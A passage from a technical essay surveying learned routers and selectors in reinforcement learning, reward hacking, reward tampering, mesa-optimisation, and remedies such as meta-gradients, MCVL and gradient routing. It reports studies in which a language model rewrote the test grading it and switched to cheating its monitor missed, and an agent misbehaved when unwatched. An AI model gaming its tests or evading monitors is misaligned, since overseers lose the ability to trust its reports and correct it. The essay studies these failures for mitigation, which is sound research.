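The definition doesn't fit perfectly. As *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out, the PPO objective averages over data from a fixed old policy, so every batch brings a new proxy. The definition is also very broad. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every partly random policy is allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Their proof relies on expected return being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so it does not carry over to the surrogate. But even PPO without a selector meets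 the extended definition whenever an oversized step raises the surrogate and lowers the return.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical threshold. It counts a policy as reward hacking if its true return is lower than that of a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. In a traffic simulation, for instance, the reference is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. For a selector, the natural reference would be the same agent with fixed, equal weights. Sun's experiment lacks this control.

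The mapping is much looser for a gate on the computation:

| | Reward hacking | Gate on the learning signal | Gate on the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Specified reward | Surrogate under the current weights | Surrogate |
| True objective | Intended reward | Return | Return |
| What training changes | The policy | The policy and the weights that define the proxy | The policy, including the gate |
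| Can the proxy rise while behaviour stays the same? | No | Yes | No |

A gate on the computation can exploit a bad reward, but so can every other parameter of the policy. The text classifiers more closely resemble reward hacking. Their designers also want an honest selection, but the loss leaves this out, much as the attic reward leaves out two rooms. A punctuation code improves the loss while making the selection less honest.

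### Reward tampering

A gate on the learning signal can change the measure itself, which brings it closer to a narrower problem called reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. An agent tampers if it inappropriately influences the process that produces the observed reward, such as the program that computes it or the information that program receives. The boat that circles for power-ups is not tampering, because the scoring rule does not change.

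In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. One number sets the reward for each rock in the goal area, and another sets the reward for each diamond. The designers want only diamonds, but the initial numbers reward rocks. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the numbers. The agent can also flip either number between $-1$ and $+1$ by standing on a certain tile. An ordinary agent gets the most observed reward by setting both to $+1$ and pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

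A router's weights resemble those two numbers, but in Sun's agent, gradient descent adjusts them after the agent has collected its batch. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if its actions can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The actions of Sun's agent don't set the router's weights, and the weights don't alter any reward. The policy doesn't need to represent the router and gains nothing within an episode by influencing it.

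Tampering requires a causal path from the agent's actions through the reward process to its reward. It does not require understanding. Everitt and his co-authors deliberately leave open how sophisticated a tampering agent must be, and remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". Sun's agent has a roundabout path of this kind, because its actions determine the batch, the batch trains the router, and the router affects what the policy learns next. An agent that valued its return over many updates might use that path, but PPO's advantages give Sun's agent no credit for doing so.

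One remedy for reward tampering is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function, so that it gains no reward by altering later versions. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function's parameters at time $t$, the agent at time $k$ maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. A close counterpart is a stop-gradient on a selector's weights, which scores each update with the weights as they stood before it.

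The remedy is more complicated for agents that plan ahead, because an agent that expects its reward function to change may try to protect the current one. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if the function will never change does not avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. PPO with detached weights is like the second agent, since it computes each update as if the weights were constant and has no incentive to preserve them.

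### Mesa-optimisation

A selector that raises the surrogate is not necessarily a small optimiser with its own goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the designer did the searching.

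The danger is that the internal objective may differ from the one used in training. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, training could produce an agent that searches for red things rather than doors. It would do well in those mazes but fail in one with blue doors.

With a learned router, gradient descent does the searching and adjusts the router as part of that search. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, whether the loss matches the designers' goal, from inner alignment, whether a learned optimiser's objective matches the loss. When a router exploits the surrogate loss, outer alignment has failed.

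Alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes selection from control in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt, and every step counts. Gradient descent is a selection process, while a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile is a controller. A chess program is both, since it plays one real game but examines many possible moves before making each one.

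A learned selector is usually not a selection process in Demski's sense. A softmax router, for example, computes its weights from the state in a single pass, without trying alternatives. A gate on the computation can form part of a controller, because it affects the agent's actions and therefore the states it reads next, but a gate on the learning signal doesn't affect anything it reads during an episode.

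There is a mathematical complication. Softmax weights are exactly the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i z_i + H(w).$$

Softmax weights maximise the weighted average of the scores plus the entropy of the weights. With scores of 1 and 0, for example, they reach 1.31, while equal weights reach 1.19. One commenter on *Selection vs Control* counts a program as an optimiser even if it finds a maximum by algebra instead of by trying options, and on that view softmax is a borderline case. But a router's scores need not predict the outcome, so maximising this sum is not the same as pursuing a goal.

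A selector over sub-policies would qualify if it used a learned model to simulate each sub-policy, predicted the returns and chose the best. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, an agent that searches a tree of predicted states while computing its action values, though its designers built that search in. The option-critic's policy over options is an intermediate case. It estimates each option's return and usually picks the option with the highest estimate, but it doesn't simulate the options.

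Demski later argued, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, that search is too ambiguous to serve as the dividing line, because there is a continuum from brute-force search through Newton's method, direct calculation and decision trees to lookup tables. Demski also argued that two equally effective systems are equally worrying whatever happens inside them. Richard Ngo objected that a definition without search would include any highly competent policy, and Demski then proposed excluding systems that are short-sighted in some sense. One of the mesa-optimisation authors, replying to the earlier essay, agreed that the damage comes from behaviour but still preferred to focus on search, because a searching system seems more likely to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations. This author had "fairly low confidence" in the argument. Even the broader definition would apply to a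 competent agent as a whole, not to the router inside it.

### Agents that maximise an internal grade

A related argument concerns an agent in which one part proposes plans, another part grades them, and the agent's only aim is a high grade. Every grader makes mistakes, and this agent looks for plans that the grader overrates. A spacecraft's planner might find a trajectory that the grader wrongly rates as a safe landing.

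The problem grows with the number of plans searched. If all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-graded of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the best-graded of 1,000 by about 3.2. Proponents of the argument conclude that designers should build agents that care directly about safe landings and use grades only to compare a few plans.

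Critics reply that this alternative has a similar weakness. Training might instil a slightly wrong value, such as a liking for landings that look good on camera, and a capable agent would pursue that value just as hard. They add that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't find its errors, and that considering just three plans is no safer if the process that generates them favours bad ones. Proponents answer that an agent with roughly correct values tries to avoid its own errors, while an agent that maximises grades seeks them out. They still disagree about which approach would work better in practice.

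This argument is about how a trained agent makes decisions, and its proponents say it excludes grades that only shape the agent during training. It therefore doesn't apply directly to Sun's router. The structure is similar, however, because gradient descent takes the planner's place and the mixed advantage is the grade. The router's case is worse in one respect, since gradient descent can alter the grader as well as search for inputs that fool it. The critics' first reply also has a counterpart here, because even without the router, the policy can learn from errors in a fixed advantage estimate.

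### Protecting the part that evaluates

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski asks how an agent can turn feedback into improvements. This is easier for predictions than for actions, because the outcome directly shows which way to correct a prediction, while the agent never learns what reward a different action would have brought. Reinforcement learning commonly solves this in two stages, training a value estimate by prediction and then using that estimate to train the policy.

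The arrangement works only if the policy's incentives don't distort the value estimate. Demski's historical example is the classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. In these systems, a small rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it. Parasitic rules appeared, which accumulated money by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves.

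In Sun's first agent, the value heads had this protection, and the router was the one unprotected part of the evaluator.

Demski nevertheless finds strict separation unsatisfying, since practical needs should influence what an agent learns to predict. A commenter on *The Credit Assignment Problem* compared the predicting part to a pocket calculator, a tool that needn't share its user's goals. The commenter suggested that the acting part could control how strongly the predictor learns from each experience, while the outcome alone determines the direction of the correction. A selector could do this by giving important states more weight in the value loss without changing the value targets.

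Another commenter doubted that two stages are necessary, because REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, learns from observed returns without a value estimate. Demski first answered that REINFORCE relies on dividing experience into episodes, but later accepted that a version with discounting doesn't need to. So a protected evaluator makes learning more efficient but isn't strictly required. However, an agent that mixes several learned advantages already relies on learned evaluators.

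### Exploitation or unstable training

A sceptic could accept these comparisons and still think the word "hacking" adds nothing. When learned loss weights fall to zero, the designer has written a loss with a bad minimum and gradient descent has found it. When a language model with expert layers crashes, its updates may simply have been too large or too noisy. Zheng and colleagues explain such crashes without appealing to exploitation. In their account, changes in expert routing make the approximation behind the surrogate more likely to break down.

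If applying a stop-gradient to a weight helps, it might be because this reduces variance in training rather than because it removes an exploit. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses a factor that shrinks as a model's routing drifts, and warns that letting gradients flow through this factor amplifies that variance.

The point about badly posed losses is correct, but it applies equally to reward hacking, which also starts from a badly specified objective. Instability is a real rival explanation because it predicts different results, and three tests can distinguish it from reward hacking.

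The first test is whether the proxy improves while the external objective gets worse. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the typical pattern with a plot in which both rise at first, then the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising. PPO with normalised advantages needs a different plot, because its surrogate starts from zero on every batch. After each update, the researcher could recompute the surrogate with the new policy but the old selector weights. For example, if the surrogate has risen to 0.10 with the new selector weights but only to 0.02 with the old ones, the selector accounts for 0.08 of the rise. If the selector is exploiting the proxy, its share should be consistently large while the return stagnates or falls. An oversized policy step could also raise the surrogate and lower the return, but the selector's share would then be small.

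In the second test, the damage should grow with the amount of optimisation. Raising the learning rate doesn't help distinguish an exploit from unstable training, since it makes both worse. Lowering the rate and training for longer is more useful, because instability should ease while an exploit should still appear later.

The third test is whether weights that covary with the objective do damage and equally variable random weights do not. To run it on a learned selector, a researcher could shuffle the selector's weights among the samples in each batch before the policy learns from them. Shuffling keeps the weights' average and spread but breaks their connection with the advantages.

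| Result | Proxy improves, objective worsens | Grows with optimisation | Biased weights do it, noise does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun's router | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hand-set token weights | Not shown directly | Not isolated | Yes |
| Selectors of words and pixels | Yes | Suggestive | Close equivalent |
| Collapse onto one expert | No, both worsen | – | – |

Sun plots no surrogate curve, and HackRate is no substitute, because a router can agree with the largest advantage without increasing the surrogate.

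The best evidence on the third test comes from Dong and colleagues' comparison of biased and independent random token weights. They set the weights by hand, so the evidence supports exploitation by the policy, not by a selector. When they corrected the bias with importance sampling, they plotted reward, accuracy, mismatch and entropy, but not the spurious part of the objective, so the first test remains unresolved. They also accept that other causes may contribute to the mismatch.

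The selectors of words and pixels do best on the first test. When Yu and colleagues gave their selector a predicted label, accuracy rose but the selections matched the human markings less well. This is also some evidence on the second test, because the label made a code easier to learn, but it gave the selector more information rather than more training. The closest equivalent for the third test comes from Jethani and colleagues, whose selector chose much better pixels when its predictor had learned from random selections, which can't carry a code.

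When a gate collapses onto one expert, or a selector and predictor lock onto the wrong sentence, the proxy score doesn't improve. Both cases fail the first test, so "hacking" is the wrong word for them.

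## Training the selector against a fixed standard or fixed components

In Target Decoupling, the designer picks the policy's horizon. Meta-gradient reinforcement learning, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns the horizon but evaluates it with a fixed discount factor.

### Testing a learned discount factor on later experience

The agent first updates its policy on a batch of experience, using the learned discount factor $\gamma$ to compute returns. The new parameters $\theta'$ therefore depend on $\gamma$. It then measures the updated policy on a later batch with a fixed discount factor $\gamma'$. If $J'$ is the result, the chain rule shows how a slightly different $\gamma$ would have changed it:

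$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \gamma} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'} \cdot \frac{d\theta'}{d\gamma}.$$

Training moves $\gamma$ in the direction that raises $J'$. In principle $\gamma$ also affected every earlier update, but in their main experiments Xu and colleagues counted only its effect on the latest update.

In the spacecraft example, braking loses 1 point now and gains 10 points 20 steps later, and the policy again chooses between braking and coasting with equal probabilities. At a learned $\gamma$ of 0.85, braking has an advantage of about $-0.31$, so an update with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the policy's score for braking by about 0.015. A higher $\gamma$ would have made the updated score higher, at a rate of about 0.23 per unit of $\gamma$. At $\gamma' = 0.99$, braking is worth 7.2 points, so raising its score increases the expected return at a rate of about 1.8. The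 product of the two rates is $+0.41$, so training raises $\gamma$.

If $J'$ also used the learned $\gamma$, its derivative would have a second term for the direct effect of $\gamma$ on $J'$. In a task with mostly positive rewards, $\gamma$ could then rise just because a higher $\gamma$ gives later rewards more weight. Fixing $\gamma'$ removes this term, so $\gamma$ can improve $J'$ only by changing the policy.

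The same change would alter the gradient for Sun's router. Suppose the policy takes one plain gradient step on the mixed advantages, without normalising them. Let $c_t$ be the rate at which making action $a_t$ more likely improves the later result. The gradient for head $j$ on that sample is then proportional to

$$c_t\, w_j\,(\hat{A}_j - \bar{A}).$$

This is the earlier softmax gradient multiplied by $c_t$. Without $c_t$, the gradient favoured the short head for the action that saves fuel but leads to a crash. If making that action more likely lowers the later return, $c_t$ is negative and the gradient favours the long head instead. Heads with larger advantages still get larger gradients, so the difference in scale remains. A single batch also gives a noisy estimate of $c_t$. Sun did not test such a router.

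The later batch should be separate from the first. Xu and colleagues warn that using the same samples for both steps may cause problems in random environments, because the errors in the two steps are then correlated. Navon and colleagues likewise trained task weights on separate examples.

### Results on Atari games

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, building on an existing agent, IMPALA. The table gives median scores as a percentage of human performance. Episodes began either from positions in human play or after a random number of idle moves. The learned $\lambda$ is the second parameter in generalized advantage estimation. Each column gives the value of $\gamma$ when the discount factor was fixed, and of $\gamma'$ when it was learned.

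| What the agent learned | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Idle starts, 0.99 | Idle starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 144.4 | 211.9 | 191.8 | 257.1 |
| $\lambda$ | 156.6 | 214.2 | 185.5 | 246.5 |
| $\gamma$ | 233.2 | 267.9 | 280.9 | 275.5 |
| Both | 221.6 | 292.9 | 242.6 | 287.6 |

Learning $\gamma$ helped in all four columns, while learning only $\lambda$ made little difference. But from idle starts, learning $\gamma$ gained only 18 points over the better hand-tuned value of 0.995. The networks for the policy and the value estimate also had to receive the current $\gamma$ as an input. Without that input, the score from human starts fell from 267.9% to 183%, below the score with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.995.

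These agents learned a single discount factor at a time, not one for each state. Xu and colleagues did learn state-dependent values in a ten-step chain that alternates between small reliable rewards and pure noise, and $\gamma$ became high in the states with reliable rewards and low in the noisy ones. But in preliminary Atari experiments, state-dependent values did not help significantly. The Atari results are therefore weak evidence about a router like Sun's, which has to pick a horizon for each situation.

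Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues (2021) report more encouraging results in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*. They trained a function that sets how much credit an action gets for each later reward, given both states and the time between them. In their motivating example, an agent takes an umbrella in the morning and benefits only on the way home. If $T-1$ unrelated rewards, each with variance $\sigma^2$, come in between, ignoring them removes a variance of $(T-1)\sigma^2$ from the advantage estimate without biasing it. The learned weights beat several existing methods on a similar task, in which the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches a door. On Atari and another standard set of tasks, they report only that the method did not hinder learning.

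The selector's inputs can matter a lot. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) used meta-gradients to set how much an agent explores in a grid where the good and bad items swap every 100,000 steps. With a policy-gradient agent, a single learned number raised the total return only from 1.24 to 1.29, on the paper's scale, while a learned function of recent rewards raised it to 1.58. With a Q-learning agent and a different outer loss, the single number raised the return from 0.58 to 1.78, so the extra input isn't always necessary.

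### When the fixed standard is wrong

The fixed $\gamma'$ is still a proxy, and Xu and colleagues describe it as one. If 0.99 discounts later rewards too heavily for the task, or the reward itself is badly specified, the learned discount factor will be optimised for the wrong objective.

The outer measurement can also fail when $\gamma'$ is well chosen, because it usually relies on a value estimate. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found that existing methods used the value head trained with the learned $\gamma$, although the outer measurement needs values at $\gamma'$. In the braking example, the landing is 19 steps away from the next state, so that state's value should be about 8.3 at $\gamma' = 0.99$. A value head trained at $\gamma = 0.85$ gives only 0.46. The outer measurement would then give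 braking a value of $-1 + 0.99 \times 0.46 \approx -0.55$ instead of $+7.2$, and training would lower $\gamma$ further.

Bonnet and colleagues' remedy is a second value head that always learns at $\gamma'$. They tested it in a toy chain where the best first choice depends on the discount factor. Starting from $\gamma = 0.95$, the uncorrected agents could not raise the discount factor and settled on a short-sighted policy, while the corrected ones solved the task. In the game Snake, starting from 0.8, both versions eventually reached the maximum return, but the corrected one learned faster. They chose low starting values to bring out the bias, so the results don't show how much damage the bias did in earlier work.

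Researchers have since applied the two-step scheme to other selectors. *AMFT* (2025) uses validation performance to set the balance between imitation and exploration when training language models to reason. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outer loss on separate data to train a coefficient in the policy's update. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical methods, describes an agent that learns the rewards and stopping rules of its options (sub-policies) this way, using new experience to judge the updated options.

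Meta-gradients do not suit every selector. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) points out that they need continuous parameters and a short, differentiable inner update. Its system writes reward programs, trains a policy with each, and is reinforced for writing programs whose policies perform well in validation. This works for discrete choices, but the gradient is noisier.

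### Freezing the components first

Meta-gradients fix the standard but let the policy and selector change together, whereas internal reinforcement learning fixes the components. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to predict the next actions and observations of expert agents. These agents visited coloured locations in a set order, either moving through a grid world or controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The data contained no rewards or goal labels.

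The researchers then froze the model and added a controller that changes its internal activations halfway through the layers. A code $z_t$ determines the change, and a switching gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines whether to keep the old code or adopt a newly proposed one, $\tilde z_t$:

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

The controller was trained to help the frozen model predict the experts' actions, with a penalty on how much information the codes carried. During this stage it had access to the whole sequence, including future steps. The loss did not explicitly penalise switching, but the gate learned to stay near 0 and jump to about 1 when the expert moved on to a new location.

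In the last stage, a new policy learned from reward to choose the codes without seeing the future, while the model and the switching gate stayed fixed. The agent had to visit more locations than before, in new orders, and received a reward only for completing the whole sequence. Random sampling from the original model succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate within a million episodes in both environments.

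When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the controller and the model jointly on the same prediction loss, the gate usually switched once at the start and never again. Later reinforcement learning with this version had a success rate near zero, even though the prediction loss had reached a minimum.

Their explanation is that pretraining builds representations of the subgoals. With a frozen model, letting the codes carry slightly more information greatly improves prediction once the switches line up with the subgoals, so minimising the loss leads to such switches for a wide range of penalties. Joint training removes this advantage, probably because a controller that sees the future can put a description of the whole route into its first code, and a model that is still learning can adapt to use it.

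The comparison leaves some doubt about how much freezing mattered, because the joint version also skipped the pretraining. A third version, pretrained and then trained jointly with the controller, would separate the two effects. The joint version also collapsed before any reward was involved, so its collapse is evidence about how selectors and components adapt to each other, not about exploitation of a policy's surrogate.

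The timing of the switches clearly mattered in these tasks. A controller that had to adopt a new code at every step started reinforcement learning with a high success rate but did not improve. This supports learned switching more strongly than the option-critic results do, although these tasks were designed to consist of clear subgoals. Freezing the model also limits what the controller can learn, since reinforcement learning can only recombine behaviour that the controller can already draw from the model.

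### Screening experience with frozen estimators

Modification-considering value learning (MCVL) controls which experience the agent learns from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies it to agents that store past experience and learn action values from it. The remedy for reward tampering is to judge future behaviour by the current reward function, and MCVL turns this into a test that the agent can run.

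When an observed reward differs enough from what a learned reward model predicts, the program makes two copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps. It then runs both policies and scores each run by

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n),$$

where $R_\psi$ is the reward model and $Q_\theta$ the learned action value. Both stay frozen during the comparison. The agent stores the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

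The guarantee assumes that the estimated return of each copy is within $\epsilon$ of its true return under the intended reward. Write $J^*_+$ and $J^*_0$ for the true returns with and without the new experience. The program rejects the experience if $J^*_+ < J^*_0 - 2\epsilon$, and never rejects experience that would raise the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 3$, for example, accepted experience can lower the true return by at most 6 points. The guarantee covers a single decision, so small losses could still add up. The assumption is also hard to meet, because the estimators must be accurate for a policy that has started to exploit the reward.

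To make the estimators accurate at the start, Opryshko and colleagues pretrain them on data without reward hacking. In four grid worlds, this data comes from versions of the task where the exploit is impossible. In three simulated robot tasks, data from random behaviour is enough because it rarely triggers the exploit. MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, with ten seeds per task. Without pretraining, it did no better than the ordinary agent.

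A simpler design, which used the frozen reward model's predictions as the reward without screening, did nearly as well. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But the policy exploited the reward model's errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above any achievable return while the true performance collapsed. Screening is therefore most useful when the frozen reward model is imperfect.

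MCVL made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. In one grid world, where a bucket makes every plant look watered, it also needed an environment model whose predictions the bucket could not distort. It would not stop the boat from circling for power-ups if the reward model had already learned to reward them. Its decisions do not come from a trained gate, and Opryshko and colleagues did not test it on agents with learned routers.

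### Assigning data to parameters

In gradient routing, the designer decides which data may update which parameters. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a stop-gradient that depends on the data. If $a$ is the output of some part of the network and $m$ a mask, the program replaces $a$ with

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a).$$

The value is still $a$, but the gradient flowing back is multiplied by $m$. When $m = 0$, the example cannot train that part through this output.

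One experiment applied the method to an agent with two experts and a gating network. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which the designers wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they wanted it to avoid. In some episodes, but not all, the designers could see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell in advance which episodes these were. In those episodes, they trained only the expert assigned to the square the agent had reached, and used an extra loss to train the gate to favour that expert. In the others, they trained the whole network as usual with PPO. They removed the ghost expert after training.

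With labels for only about 4% of episodes, the resulting agent reached the diamond 70% of the time in the hardest test cases, where the ghost was closer and nobody was watching. An agent that was instead penalised for being seen reaching the ghost learned to go there whenever the ghost was closer and nobody was watching. The policy's loss still trained the gate in most episodes, so gradient routing did not require completely separating the gate from that loss.

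Cloud and colleagues suggest that a few labelled examples create useful features in the assigned part, and that learning from similar unlabelled examples then concentrates there. They call this absorption. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found evidence for it in small language models, where unlabelled examples in the language to be removed mostly updated the removable parameters. Leakage into the rest of the network decreased as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, their improved version of the method removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering the articles did, but slowed general learning by 6%.

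Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the method against reward hacking in language models. They added two sets of neurons to a frozen model, one to keep and one to remove. A monitor flagged some of the responses that exploited the reward. Flagged responses updated only the removable set, and all others updated both.

In one of their toy tasks, answers to questions about colour earn extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor misses "indeed". When they used the monitor to penalise flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed". With gradient routing, the monitor does not lower the reward for flagged answers, so training has little reason to favour the word it misses. (In the toy tasks, a small share of the training still used a penalty.)

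The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles where the model could rewrite the test that graded it. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating. When that kind was penalised, the model switched to another in about 26% of responses. After gradient routing and removal, it cheated in 1.6% of responses, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible. Without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of responses after one set of neurons was removed, so the assignment of data mattered.

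Ward and colleagues regard their evidence for absorption as weak. In the arithmetic task, a simpler explanation is that the model had already learned the detectable form of cheating and had little to gain from finding another. They also report two kinds of failure. A model that cheats in every response cannot learn the intended behaviour, because it never produces it. Useful abilities can also end up in the removable set and be lost when that set is removed.

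### Comparing the separations

For most designs, the last column of the table describes a gap between the external objective and what now guides the selection.

| Design | Path cut | What guides selection instead | Measured result | New failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-based horizon weights | Policy's loss to weights | Small one-step errors | Poor return | Favours horizons that are easy to predict |
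| Target Decoupling | Short-horizon advantages to policy | Designer's choice of 0.999 | No significant gain ($p = 0.316$) | The fixed horizon may not suit the task |
| AdaGamma's revised loss | Discount factor to its own target | Agreement with a five-step return | Discount factors vary 15 times as much | Depends on a hand-set reference |
| Softmax gate over action values | Gate to the target's horizon | Accurate undiscounted values | 36–40 of 40 points | Often settles on poorer horizons |
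| Task weights from separate examples | Training loss to weights | Loss on the separate examples | Ignores a misleading task | Needs representative extra data |
| Alternating router and module training | Task loss to router | Best stored choices | Perplexity 229.7, against 240.8 with policy gradient | Needs a stored choice for every example |
| DeepSeek's bias rule | Balancing to router's scores | Original scores plus a bias towards equal use | More specialisation than micro-batch balancing | Can pick the second-best expert |
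| Routing replay | Current router to choice of experts | Recorded choices | Prevents some crashes; little gain in stable runs | Newly favoured experts get no training |
| Termination Critic | Reward to stopping rule | Predictable endings | Faster learning in FourRooms | Useless endings, or none |
| REAL-X | Selector's choices to predictor's training | Accuracy of a predictor trained on random selections | 86.7%, against 56.9% with joint training | Can select more irrelevant features |
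| A2R | First predictor to selector | Second predictor, which reads a weighted mixture of the text | Wrong sentence in 41.5% of aroma reviews, down from 80.5% | Can still lock onto the wrong sentence |
| DeepSeek's detached indexer | Language-modelling loss to indexer | Main attention weights | No substantial loss of performance | Can drop useful tokens with low attention |
| Meta-gradients | Learned discount factor to outer measure | Later return at a fixed discount factor | 267.9% on Atari, against 211.9% | A biased outer value estimate |
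| Internal reinforcement learning | Controller's loss and reward to base model | Prediction of experts' actions, then reward | High success, against near zero with joint training | Limited by what the frozen model has learned |
| MCVL | Rejected experience to agent | Score from frozen estimators | Close to training on the true reward in seven tasks | Admits exploits that the estimators already value |
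| Gradient routing | Labelled data to protected parameters | Designer's labels, plus the policy's loss | Diamond reached in 70% of hard cases | Can remove useful abilities |
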